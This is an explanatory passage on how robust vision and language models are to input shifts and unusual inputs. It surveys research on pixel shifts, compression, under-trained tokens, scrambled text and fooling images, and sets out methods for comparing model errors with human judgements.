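The first column shows the risk for a user who happens to frame a picture one pixel differently, and that risk is fairly small. The other two columns matter more if someone can try several framings and choose among the answers. A changed label is not always a new error, because the first answer may have been wrong.

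The figure of about 40 percent in Shifman and Weiss's summary is the share of pictures whose closest match changed under at least one shift of a single pixel. To find the closest match, Shifman and Weiss used each network's internal features to compare the picture with 1,300 others of the same category. A changed match matters for a program that searches for similar images, but the picture's label often stays the same.

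The shift changes where the network's sampling points fall on the picture. Many networks reduce the resolution in stages, for example by keeping only every second value in each row. An edge that fell on a value the network keeps may now fall on one it discards. Vision transformers can have a similar problem because a shift moves part of an object from one patch to the next. A one-pixel shift doesn't matter to a person looking for the object.

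Redesigning the model can remove much of the problem. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a standard transformer kept its label for 91.4 percent of pictures after a random shift, and a redesigned version kept it for 99.5 percent, with almost the same accuracy. But these were cyclic shifts, in which pixels pushed off one side reappear on the other. Shifman and Weiss found that a network built to withstand cyclic shifts still changed its label for 2.7 percent of pictures under the worst realistic one-pixel shift.

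Their own remedy needs no retraining. A fixed rule scores every possible window in the picture and passes the highest-scoring one to the network. After a small shift, the rule usually selects the same window. With DINOv2, this reduced label changes under the worst one-pixel shift from 6.6 to 1.3 percent, but lowered accuracy from 84.1 to 82.7 percent.

### Resizing and compression

Most photographs have far more pixels than a classifier accepts, so a program has to shrink them first. If it shrinks a picture from 2,240 to 224 pixels across, each new pixel replaces a square of 100 old ones. Some programs average the pixels in the square, while others copy the nearest old pixel and ignore the rest. Copying a single pixel can turn fine patterns, such as the weave of a shirt, into jagged ones that were not in the scene.

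Even programs that nominally use the same method can give different results. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) compares two common image libraries and reports that the difference between their outputs may not be obvious in real photographs but can make a model less robust.

Compression introduces another difference. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) explains how JPEG, the usual format for photographs, works. The encoder separates brightness from colour and stores the colour more coarsely. It then divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. The rounding mostly removes detail that people hardly see.

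Opening the file can also change the pixels. According to *SysNoise* (2023), three widely used programs produce different colour values from the same JPEG file, partly because some use a faster and less exact calculation. A network trained on images opened with one of these programs was less accurate when tested on images opened with another. Moving a model from a research server to a phone could cause such a shift, although the photographs would look the same.

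In both cases, the fine pattern of pixel values changes while the visible objects stay the same. The relabelling experiments with altered CIFAR-10 pictures suggest that networks can use such patterns to predict labels, so these changes plausibly affect networks, though not necessarily by much. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) finds that a classifier's results still depend on how software resizes the picture, but does not claim that classifiers are exceptionally fragile to this. Changing the resizing software is also a much milder test than compressing a picture until blocks become visible, so results for one should not be assumed to hold for the other.

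### Do newer vision-language models still have this problem?

Training on far more data has not made small changes harmless. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) asked vision-language models questions about pictures, then shifted the pictures by a few pixels, rescaled them with added borders, or reworded the questions. Two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, frequently changed their answers after such edits.

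*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) mainly tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model from 2025. The researchers changed each picture in several ways that preserved its meaning, and repeated the experiment on four sets of 3,500 pictures. For about 37.6 percent of the pictures, at least one change altered the model's answer.

This figure depends on how many changes the researchers tried. If nine independent changes each alter 5 percent of the answers, the chance that at least one alters a given answer is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 percent. In practice, many of the altered answers probably come from the same uncertain pictures. A tester should therefore report the rate for each kind of change as well as the total.

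These tests cover a small model and two commercial models that are no longer the newest, so they cannot show how often the strongest models of late 2026 change their answers. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* also describes a practical use for small models, because the stability of their answers helped predict, with high precision, whether a much larger commercial model had answered correctly.

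### Ordinary strings that a language model has hardly seen

A language model receives text as a series of *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into these tokens. Developers build its vocabulary from a large collection of text, typically by joining characters that often occur together. A common word usually becomes one token, while a rare name breaks into several.

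Each token has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, which the model learns during training. In simplified form, a training step changes the embedding e of token t like this:

new e_t = old e_t − η × (∂L/∂e_t)

Here L is the loss and η sets the step size. If the token does not occur in the text for that step, the model's prediction does not depend on the token's input embedding, so the last term is zero. The embedding of a token that almost never occurs in training therefore stays close to its random starting values.

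Ordinary-looking text can be new to a model when developers build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token in the vocabulary of some early GPT models. The usual explanation is that the name was frequent in the tokenizer's text but very rare in the model's training text. When users asked a model to repeat the name, it could answer with an unrelated word.

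In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a way to find under-trained tokens automatically. They checked the tokenizer for suspicious entries, looked for tokens whose learned numbers resembled those of unused ones, and then prompted the model to repeat the candidates. They found under-trained tokens in a wide range of language models.

A person can easily copy an unfamiliar username because its letters are familiar. The model receives the whole name as one token, which it has learned almost nothing about. A slightly misspelled version may cause less trouble, because the tokenizer could split it into common pieces. Since each model family can have its own tokenizer and training data, a string that causes trouble in one model may be harmless in another.

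### The same question in a different format

Formatting can matter even when every token is common. Someone might label the parts of an exercise "Question:" and "Answer:", or "QUESTION -" and "ANSWER -". The meaning is the same, but the model receives a different sequence of tokens.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much prompt formatting affects accuracy. They gave language models prompts with a few solved examples and varied details such as capitalization, spacing and the marks between fields. The largest difference in accuracy they found between formats on the same task was 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Formatting still affected accuracy in larger models, with more solved examples, and after training to follow instructions. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted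 how well it worked for another.

These prompts are less clearly out-of-distribution (OOD). A model may have seen both formats many times, but more often with one kind of task than with another. The scoring could also exaggerate the effect if it marks correct answers wrong for being worded differently than expected. A tester should read a sample of the supposed errors before concluding that the format made the model worse at the task.

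*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* offers the closest comparison here for newer models. It found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash still changed their answers after harmless rewording, which suggests that the problem persists in models newer than those Sclar and colleagues tested. But the questions were about pictures, and rewording changes more than punctuation does, so the result doesn't show how much formatting alone affects current models. People overlook such differences because they focus on the question's meaning.

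### Testing people on the same two sets

If a model does worse on a second set of inputs, the second set may simply be harder. To separate this from a shift that affects only the model, a tester needs people's scores on both sets. With model accuracies M₁ and M₂ and human accuracies P₁ and P₂, the extra loss for the model is:

(M₁ − M₂) − (P₁ − P₂)

For Shankar and colleagues' full sets, this is 7.9 points for ResNet-50 and 5.3 for FixRes. The people should see the two sets mixed together, without knowing which is which, and have the same answer options as the model. The same reviewers should also use the same rules to decide which answers are valid in each set. Otherwise, the comparison will have the problem that weakens the study of 315 networks.

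Accuracy alone can hide a difference in difficulty, because people who take their time may get nearly everything right on both sets. It helps to record how long they take and to set a time limit close to what users would have in practice. To find out whether users would notice the change, the tester also has to ask participants whether they did, since a person can see that a picture has changed and still label it correctly.

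In tests that shift a picture or reformat a question, each person should see only the original or the altered version, so that memory of one does not help with the other. Many language models generate text partly at random, so as a control, the tester should also submit the unchanged input to the model several times and count how often the answer changes.

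## Inputs that look strange to people but are routine for the model

An image classifier trained on photographs covered in static may recognise the objects in them better than a person can. A classifier may also confidently label an abstract pattern "guitar", but that confidence is worthless because the pattern has no right answer. Users can easily confuse these two cases, because both inputs look odd and both get confident labels.

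### Networks that trained on distorted photographs

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people and networks on photographs distorted in twelve ways, including blurring, rotation and added noise. As in the cue-conflict test, participants saw each picture briefly (here for 200 milliseconds) and clicked on one of 16 categories. Most of the experiments had only five or six participants, but participants gave 82,880 answers in total.

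The researchers first tested three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They did about as well as people on greyscale pictures, but worse on most of the other distortions, and much worse on noise, blur and rotation. With strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every picture. A user would have been right to distrust these networks' answers on noisy photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks from scratch, each on one kind of distortion. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. The noisy pictures looked just as bad to people as before, so a user could not have told by looking at the pictures which networks would handle them well.

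Two of these networks trained on different kinds of noise. *Salt-and-pepper noise* turns a random share of the pixels black or white, while *uniform noise* makes each pixel lighter or darker by a random amount. For a pixel with brightness v:

salt-and-pepper noise: v′ = v with probability 1 − p, otherwise black or white

uniform noise: v′ = v + u, where u is a random number between −w and w

Each network's accuracy fell almost to chance on the noise that the other had trained on. One possible reason is that salt-and-pepper noise leaves some pixels unchanged, so a network can learn to ignore the specks and use the rest. That strategy would fail on uniform noise, which changes nearly every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues did not test this explanation.

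To a person, both kinds of noise just look grainy. The researchers formally tested people only on uniform noise, but their informal comparisons suggested that people would do about equally well on salt-and-pepper noise. This is plausible, but no measurements confirm it.

Training on a wider range of distortions did not solve the problem. Two more networks each trained on eight kinds of picture, leaving out one of the two noises, and did well on all eight. On the noise left out, they scored only 11 to 14 percent. Guessing gives about 6 percent, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70 percent. So even a network that has handled many odd-looking inputs may fail on a new one.

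### Blur and noise in today's training data

Models trained on web pictures are more likely to have seen distorted pictures than models trained on clean ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned web pictures, and easily found noise, blur and digital damage similar to the distortions in ImageNet-C, an older test set. A blurred photograph that was out-of-distribution (OOD) for a network trained on clean ImageNet pictures may be fairly ordinary for a model trained on LAION.

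Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. They tested 58 models and 19 people. The people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and could earn a bonus for high accuracy. The best models roughly matched the best person on three of the distortions and did much better on the other three. People still beat every model on the strongest version of one distortion, which redraws the picture as bent vertical lines.

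This is a large change from 2018, though it did not happen all at once. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) already reported that the best models matched or exceeded people on most of its sets of distorted pictures. But the comparison in *LAION-C* takes the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people for each distortion, so a particular user's model may do much worse.

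Li and colleagues also trained a large vision transformer further on about 336,000 pictures with the new distortions. The table shows its accuracy in percent before and after.

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitches | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Brightness checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes on top | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers on top | 24.6 | 67.4 |
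| None | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Training more than halved the network's error rate on every distortion, although the test pictures looked the same to people before and after. Li and colleagues suspect that the network learned to use features that people would not.

The checkerboard pictures were probably out of distribution for this network, but it still classified 88.2 percent of them correctly before the extra training. Its accuracy was much lower on the pictures with stickers.

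### Scrambled letters

Language models can also handle text that looks badly damaged. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters of every word in recent news sentences, which changes how the tokenizer splits the words. For example, "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters" became "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". They asked models to restore the original sentences and measured the remaining errors by *edit distance*, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. GPT-4 reduced the edit distance by more than 95 percent.

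In a second test, the models answered multiple-choice questions about the scrambled sentences. A model may sometimes guess the answer from the question alone, so Cao and colleagues also replaced the letters with random ones and used the resulting accuracy as a baseline:

share kept = (A_scrambled − A_random) / (A_original − A_random)

GPT-4 kept 87.8 percent of its performance on this measure, far more than the other models. On mathematical word problems with scrambled questions but intact numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 66.9 to 64.2 percent, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 52.8 to 29.9 percent. These models are old now, but the comparison shows that the same strange text can be easy for one model and hard for another.

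Cao and colleagues did not test people, and they do not know why GPT-4 did so well. They suggest that its training text may have contained many errors, that it may have been trained to repair damaged text, or that the ability comes with scale. Typing errors are common on the web, but long passages with every word fully scrambled are probably rare, so the result is only weak evidence that GPT-4's training data included such text, even though it is good evidence of competence.

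Scrambled words also keep more information than they seem to. Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, considers a milder case, in which the order of the letters inside a word is lost. "Form" and "from" then become identical, but Sperduti argues that relatively few English words are affected, and that their contexts usually differ enough for a model to tell them apart. BERT models trained from scratch on scrambled Wikipedia text lost less performance than expected.

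### Shuffled words

If the words are intact but in the wrong order, the correct answer is less clear. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so a shuffled version could mean either.

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, studied models that decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers shuffled both sentences in each pair so that no word stayed in its original position, and made 100 versions of each pair. For 98.7 percent of the pairs in MNLI, a standard test set, RoBERTa gave at least one shuffled version the original correct label. That figure is not very impressive, because a model guessing among the three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

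The average is more informative. RoBERTa gave the correct label to an average of 70.7 percent of the shuffled versions of each pair it had classified correctly in normal order. Together with its results on the pairs it originally got wrong, this implies an accuracy of about 67 percent on shuffled text, compared with 90.6 percent on normal text. RoBERTa was also usually confident when it gave a shuffled pair the correct label.

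Sinha and colleagues gave 200 shuffled pairs to two experts in the task, who got 58 and 38 percent right. The researchers had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so its score was 100 percent by design. The experts clearly found the task hard, but the study does not show how much better than them RoBERTa would do on a random sample.

RoBERTa may have got many of these pairs right because particular words gave away the label. *Out of Order* (2020) found that models based on BERT often gave the same answers regardless of word order, except on tasks that depend on it, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A model can do well on the other tasks without using word order, even if it cannot tell who chased whom.

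Newer models show a similar pattern. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed all the nouns from test sentences and measured how much of their above-chance performance the models kept. GPT-4o kept 56 percent on MNLI but only 26 percent on ANLI, a harder version of the task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49 and 25 percent. The gap between the two test sets was even larger when the words were shuffled. A good score on damaged text can therefore mean that the test was easy to pass without the missing information.

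A control with random words helps show how much the original words contribute. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models written reasoning for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and asked for the final answer. The models still scored between 62 and 90 percent when the words were shuffled, but less than 3 percent when the words were replaced with random ones. The models clearly used the original words, though extracting an answer from someone else's reasoning is easier than solving the problem.

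Developers can also train a model to be less confident about shuffled text. Sinha and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, and its accuracy on normal MNLI pairs stayed at about 90 percent. The share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4 to 32.8 percent, roughly what would happen if the model gave nearly all shuffled pairs the same label. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) instead adds a separate answer for invalid input, which is more useful because users can't tell an arbitrary label from any other answer.

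### Strings that nobody would write

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for strings that two small language models could turn back into ordinary English sentences. In these strings, fragments of code, punctuation and foreign words surround pieces of the original sentence. They then gave the strings to other models, with questions in plain English.

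Some of the strings described things that do not exist, so the models could not answer from memory. GPT-4o answered 88 percent of questions about these strings correctly, compared with 98 percent for the original text. On simple math problems, its accuracy fell from 95 to 53 percent. When the researchers only shuffled the original words and inserted exclamation marks, its accuracy was even lower, at 61 percent on the questions and 25 percent on the math problems.

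The main experiments did not test people, who might also be able to answer some of the questions. The strange version of a sentence about a company's share price, for example, still contains the company's name and "20%". The larger drop on the mathematical problems suggests that GPT-4o could find such details more easily than it could work out how they were related.

These strings were almost certainly not in GPT-4o's training data, but a model can also learn a strange form of language directly. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) trained GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on systematically altered English. The models learned the altered versions when these preserved the full meaning of the text. For a model trained only on an altered version, that version would be familiar and ordinary English might be out of distribution.

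### Confident answers to images that people cannot recognise

In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune published a well-known demonstration of *fooling images*, patterns that mean nothing to people but that a trained network labels with high confidence. They produced them with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly changes images and keeps the ones the network labels more confidently.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, starts from real photographs instead. Each photograph x has a correct label y, and a program produces an altered version x′ that meets two conditions:

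distance(x, x′) > ε and f(x′) = y

The first condition requires a large change to the pixels, and the second requires the network f to keep the original label. With a large enough ε, the object becomes coloured noise.

On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 used to make the images still labeled 100 percent of them correctly, with confidence close to 1. The study included only images that met the second condition, so the 100 percent does not measure the network's skill. Borji used another network, VGG-11, as a stand-in for people, and its accuracy fell to 48.5 percent at the largest alteration.

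Borji also ran a pilot with five people. They recognised 85 percent of the unaltered pictures but only about 8 percent of the most altered ones, and usually chose "cannot tell". The 8 percent figure comes from 12 answers, with a confidence interval from 0 to 25 percent, but people seem to have done much worse than VGG-11. Another network can therefore be a poor substitute for human participants.

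The images are also specific to the model they were made for. At the second-largest alteration, VGG-11 gave the original label to half of the images made for ResNet-18. On larger photographs, VGG-16 kept the label for only 10 percent of the images made for ResNet-152, and for none at the largest alteration. The program may have added faint patterns that one network treats as evidence for the label, like the non-robust features in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments. The study shows that such images are possible, but users are unlikely to come across them by accident.

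Two out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors that use the network's outputs flagged none of the altered CIFAR-10 images. A third, which uses the network's internal features, flagged all of them, but someone who knows about this detector can evade it.

ResNet-18 gives these images the same label as the original photograph because the program searched for images with that property, so it would be misleading to say that the network recognises them better than people do. In the noise experiments, by contrast, the researchers distorted the pictures without using the network, so its accuracy showed that it could still use what remained of the object.

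### The cost of distrusting every strange input

Ignoring a model whenever an input looks strange can mean losing many correct answers. The transformer in *LAION-C* gave the right answer for 88.2 percent of the checkerboard pictures before it had trained on them, so a user who ignored it on these pictures would lose about 88 correct answers for every 12 errors avoided. A user who knows about fooling images might still follow this rule, which loses nothing when an image has no right answer.

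Whether this is a bad trade depends on what the user does instead. If A_model is the model's accuracy on these inputs and A_fallback is the accuracy of the alternative, distrusting the model changes overall accuracy by:

A_fallback − A_model

A user who ignores the model on a strange-looking input must often rely on their own judgement, and they may find that input hard too. On the checkerboard pictures, the best model did much better than the best person. If the user can turn to a reliable laboratory test or a second photograph instead, ignoring the model may be sensible even when it is usually right. Some errors are also more harmful than others, and a user might accept losing many correct answers to avoid one dangerous mistake.

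These calculations assume that users ignore the model's answers to strange inputs. Researchers have to measure how often real users do this.

### Testing an odd-looking class of inputs

Before telling users to distrust a class of inputs, a tester should find out whether the model really does badly on it.

1. **Define the class by its cause.** "Grainy pictures" is too broad, because it would include both kinds of noise in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment. "Pictures taken with this camera in poor light" is better. Ask the developer whether the training data included such inputs, or search the data if they are public.
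2. **Establish the right answers independently.** Use the original version of a distorted input, a second photograph or a laboratory result. If an input has no right answer, leave it out of the accuracy score and check separately whether the model declines to answer.
3. **Score a random sample.** Include ordinary inputs with the same mix of answers for comparison. To estimate an accuracy of about p to within a margin of m, the tester needs roughly n = p(1 − p)(1.96/m)² inputs. For an accuracy near 80 percent and a margin of 5 points, that is about 246.
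4. **Add a control without the useful content.** Replace scrambled letters with random ones, or keep the noise but remove the object. If the model still scores well above chance, the questions or answer options are probably giving away the answers. Also record its confidence on the control, because high confidence there means that users cannot rely on it as a warning.
5. **Test similar-looking inputs with a different cause.** If the model handles one kind of grain and fails on another, users will need a way to check the source of the picture, since they cannot go by its appearance.
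6. **Test the fallback on the same inputs.** If users would otherwise decide for themselves, give a group of them the inputs without the model's answers. A warning is justified if the fallback does better, or if the model's errors are too costly to accept. If neither does well enough, users need a better input or a different method.

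## Measuring how far a person's sense of the unfamiliar departs from the model's errors

Testing a model on one class of odd-looking inputs shows whether it can handle that class, but not whether users' impressions predict its errors in general. To find that out, a tester has to give people and the model the same inputs, ask people to rate how odd each input looks, and compare those ratings with the model's errors.

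### Collecting ratings, answers and errors

1. Draw a random sample of the inputs that the model receives in use, and establish the right answers independently.
2. Ask users how odd each input looks, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. Hide the model's answer, because a wrong answer could make an ordinary input seem strange.
3. Ask users to do the model's task on the same inputs, and record which ones they get wrong. Shuffle the order separately for each person. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, point out that people may make more mistakes towards the end of an experiment because they are tired. If everyone saw the inputs in the same order, their errors would coincide for that reason alone.
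4. Run the model on the same inputs and record its errors.

Steps 2 and 3 are separate because an input can look odd and still be easy. In the data that Xu and colleagues analysed, people's accuracy on sketches, and on photographs turned on their side, did not differ significantly from their accuracy on undistorted photographs, though anyone would notice that such pictures are unusual. Conversely, an X-ray can look ordinary to a doctor who then misses the disease.

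An AUC can summarise how well the oddness ratings predict the model's errors. It is the chance that a randomly chosen input the model got wrong has a higher oddness rating than a randomly chosen input it got right. An AUC close to 0.5 means the ratings don't help predict errors.

### An invented example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a model receives 1,000 cases, of which 100 are out-of-distribution (OOD). It errs on 30 percent of the OOD cases and 5 percent of the other 900, so we expect 30 + 45 = 75 errors. Users find 60 cases odd, but only 10 of these are OOD. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that among both OOD and in-distribution cases, those that users find odd are no harder for the model than the others.

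If users reject the model's answers to the 60 odd-looking cases, the expected number of errors they remove is:

10 × 0.30 + 50 × 0.05 = 5.5

They also lose 54.5 correct answers. The model errs on 9.2 percent of the odd-looking cases and 7.4 percent of the others, so ordinary-looking cases are almost as risky as odd-looking ones. The AUC is about 0.51.

The result depends on how many of the 60 odd-looking cases are OOD. The table keeps everything else the same.

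| OOD cases among the 60 | Errors removed | Error rate, odd-looking | Error rate, others | Correct answers lost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5.0% | 7.7% | 19 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.3 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 9.2% | 7.4% | 9.9 |
| 30 | 10.5 | 17.5% | 6.9% | 4.7 |
| 60 | 18 | 30.0% | 6.1% | 2.3 |

Users who picked 60 cases at random would include about 6 OOD cases, so that row shows the result when their impressions don't help them find OOD cases. If they include fewer than 6, the cases that look odd to them are less likely to be OOD than the rest, which can happen if users mostly notice peculiarities that were common in training.

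The fallback matters here too. Suppose the odd-looking cases go to a second reader who is wrong with probability f, and let q be the share of them that are OOD. Rejecting them reduces the total number of errors if:

q > (f − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.05)

q has to exceed 0.2 (12 of the 60 cases) if the fallback is wrong 10 percent of the time, and 0.6 (36 of the 60) if it is wrong 20 percent of the time. The users in the original example fall short of both thresholds, so rejecting the cases would slightly increase the number of errors.

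If there is no fallback, rejecting the 60 cases in the original example prevents 5.5 errors but leaves all 60 without an answer. That is worthwhile only if an error is more than about 11 times as bad as a missing answer.

Even if users found only OOD cases odd, 57 of the 75 errors would remain. Of these, 12 are in the 40 OOD cases that looked ordinary. The other 45 are in the in-distribution cases and would remain even if users recognized every OOD case as unfamiliar.

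A real test of this size could not distinguish these users from users who guess. With 60 odd-looking cases, the model's error rate on those cases has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points, but it differs from the error rate on ordinary-looking cases by less than 2 points. Detecting such a difference would take more than 1,000 odd-looking cases. A tester can deliberately collect extra ones, as long as the report gives the two rates separately.

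### How hard a distortion is for people

Xu and colleagues scored each distortion by how much it lowered people's accuracy, rather than by collecting oddness ratings. This makes it possible to compare distortions that have no common scale, such as blur and low contrast.

Their score first converts each accuracy a into a logit:

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. A fall from 95 to 90 percent doubles the number of errors, and it counts for almost four times as much as a fall from 55 to 50 percent. The human OOD score is then:

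score = (mean logit on distorted pictures − mean logit on undistorted pictures) / spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the logits on undistorted pictures, so the score measures the drop in units of normal variation between results. For example, if accuracy falls from 95 to 70 percent, the logit falls from 2.94 to 0.85. With a spread of 0.5, the score is −2.10 / 0.5, or about −4.2.

In Xu and colleagues' data, the mean logit on undistorted pictures was 2.14, or an accuracy of about 89 percent, and the spread was 0.28. An accuracy of 70 percent would therefore score −4.6. With this smaller spread, the fall from 95 to 70 percent would score −7.5. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same undistorted results as a reference.

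The researchers calculated scores for every type and strength of distortion, with four participants for each. They then fitted overlapping bell curves to the scores, and four curves gave the best fit. They treat these as four regimes:

| Regime | People's accuracy | Agreement between people's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Close to normal | Hard to measure, because there are few errors |
| Near-OOD | Moderately lower | High: people tend to fail on the same pictures |
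| Far-OOD | Much lower | Lower, and it depends more on the distortion |
| Extreme-OOD | No better than guessing | Very low |

The boundary of the far-OOD regime is the least certain because relatively few distortions had scores in that range. Xu and colleagues leave out the extreme regime when they compare models with people, since agreement means little when nobody can recognise anything.

These names can mislead because "OOD" here describes people's performance, not a model's training data. For a tester, the important sets of inputs are those with a human score near zero on which the model's accuracy drops sharply, because users will have no difficulty with these inputs that might warn them the model could fail.

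### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different inputs. *Error consistency*, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced for comparing people with networks, measures how far they succeed and fail on the same ones. It uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on this share of inputs:

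c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency compares this with the share actually observed, c_obs:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two observers who are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82 percent of inputs by chance. If they actually agree on 86 percent, κ is 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. On 1,000 inputs, each observer would make 100 errors and they would share 30 of them, compared with 10 if their errors were unrelated. Even with 86 percent agreement, 70 of each observer's errors are on inputs that the other gets right.

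*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives another way to interpret κ. For two equally accurate observers, κ would be 0.22 if one copied the other on 22 percent of inputs and answered independently on the rest.

The maximum possible κ is lower when people and the model differ in accuracy. Suppose people are right on 70 percent of inputs and a model on 95 percent. Even if people also fail on every input the model gets wrong, the two agree on only 75 percent of inputs, and κ is 0.22. That value would indicate weak agreement if their accuracies were equal, but here it is the highest possible. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) suggests that differences in accuracy explain at least part of the low agreement between people and networks in *Beyond accuracy*.

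Small experiments also give imprecise estimates of κ. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the confidence interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy near 75 percent and no higher than 90 percent. A tester whose users rarely make mistakes may have to choose harder inputs to measure κ, but should not use those inputs to estimate the model's everyday error rate.

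Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer each observer gave, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes. If a person calls a blurred dog a cat and the model calls it a truck, they count as agreeing. Xu and colleagues therefore add *misclassification agreement*, which measures how often the wrong answers match, again beyond chance, on pictures that both observers got wrong. The two measures can differ considerably. When contrast was very low, people largely failed on the same pictures but seldom gave the same wrong answer.

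High agreement has both an advantage and a drawback for a user. If a model fails where people fail, a user who finds an input hard has a reason to doubt the model, but is also likely to be wrong and so unable to correct it. If the errors are unrelated, the user gets no warning of the model's mistakes but will often catch them by checking the answer. Xu and colleagues regard human-like errors as more predictable and therefore more acceptable, which fits the first case better than the second.

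### How closely the models matched people

Xu and colleagues compared 31 models with people, using data from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. For each distortion, they averaged a model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided that average by the agreement between people. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model's errors resembled a person's as much as another person's did.

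They conclude that no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. That holds overall, but not on every measure. Under moderate distortion, several models' wrong answers matched people's almost as often as people's wrong answers matched each other's.

The paper is inconsistent about which networks are closer to people. According to its abstract, convolutional networks are closer than vision transformers in the near-OOD regime, and transformers are closer in the far-OOD regime. Its introduction reverses this, but the detailed results support the abstract. Convolutional networks ranked significantly higher than transformers under moderate distortion and significantly lower under severe distortion, where their error consistency with people was almost zero for blur and uniform noise.

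Models trained on pictures paired with text, such as CLIP and BLIP, ranked high in both regimes. They were also trained on different data from most of the other networks, so their architecture may not be the reason. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of architecture and training data.

These rankings don't justify choosing a model by its family. The transformers were often more accurate than the convolutional networks on undistorted pictures, even though their errors under moderate distortion were less like people's. And a model whose errors resemble users' errors on slightly blurred pictures may make quite different errors from users when the blur gets worse.

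### Do these tests give people enough credit?

Zhou and Firestone (2019) argued that people can make sense of images designed to fool machines, and Firestone (2020) argued that poor performance on a test does not prove a lack of ability. On this view, tests like those above may underrate what people see, because a participant who glimpses a picture and has to click on one of 16 categories may have noticed much more than the answer shows.

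In Xu and colleagues' data, people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* explains that this limit was chosen because the networks process a picture in a single pass, and longer viewing would let people process it repeatedly. The paper notes that people might do better with more time.

Agreement between people who had the same time limit doesn't settle how far they differ from a network with no such limit. If a short glimpse makes small objects hard for everyone to see, people will fail on the same pictures. This raises their agreement with each other without raising their agreement with the network.

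Longer viewing does not always restore people's advantage. In Li and colleagues' *LAION-C* tests, the best models were as accurate as people who had 2.5 seconds per picture. This comparison of accuracy does not show whether the models and the people failed on the same pictures.

Another response is to make the learning conditions more equal. Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024), in *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, note that people usually learn from continuous experience through several senses, while networks learn from still pictures. They therefore taught people and networks the same three categories of invented 3D objects, using the same 36 pictures. Both went through six rounds of training with feedback, each followed by a test without feedback on 51 new pictures. The networks had already trained on ImageNet, to make up for some of what adults already know about objects.

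The networks needed about as little data as people did, which suggests that some supposed differences come from unequal conditions. But people did well on new pictures as soon as they did well on the training pictures, while the networks improved on the training pictures first and on new ones only later. The human results come from just seven people, because Huber and colleagues excluded five of their twelve participants, mostly for showing no sign of learning. People still had a time limit, so the experiment addresses the objection about learning better than the one about viewing time.

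The objection matters most to researchers who want to know what human vision can do in principle. Someone who has to predict how users will judge a model's inputs needs to know what they notice at work. If a radiologist spends two minutes on an X-ray and can zoom in, the test should allow both. A test with unlimited time would overstate what a moderator notices when spending one second on each picture. The test should also let users answer that something looks wrong even when they cannot name it.

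### Have newer models moved closer to people?

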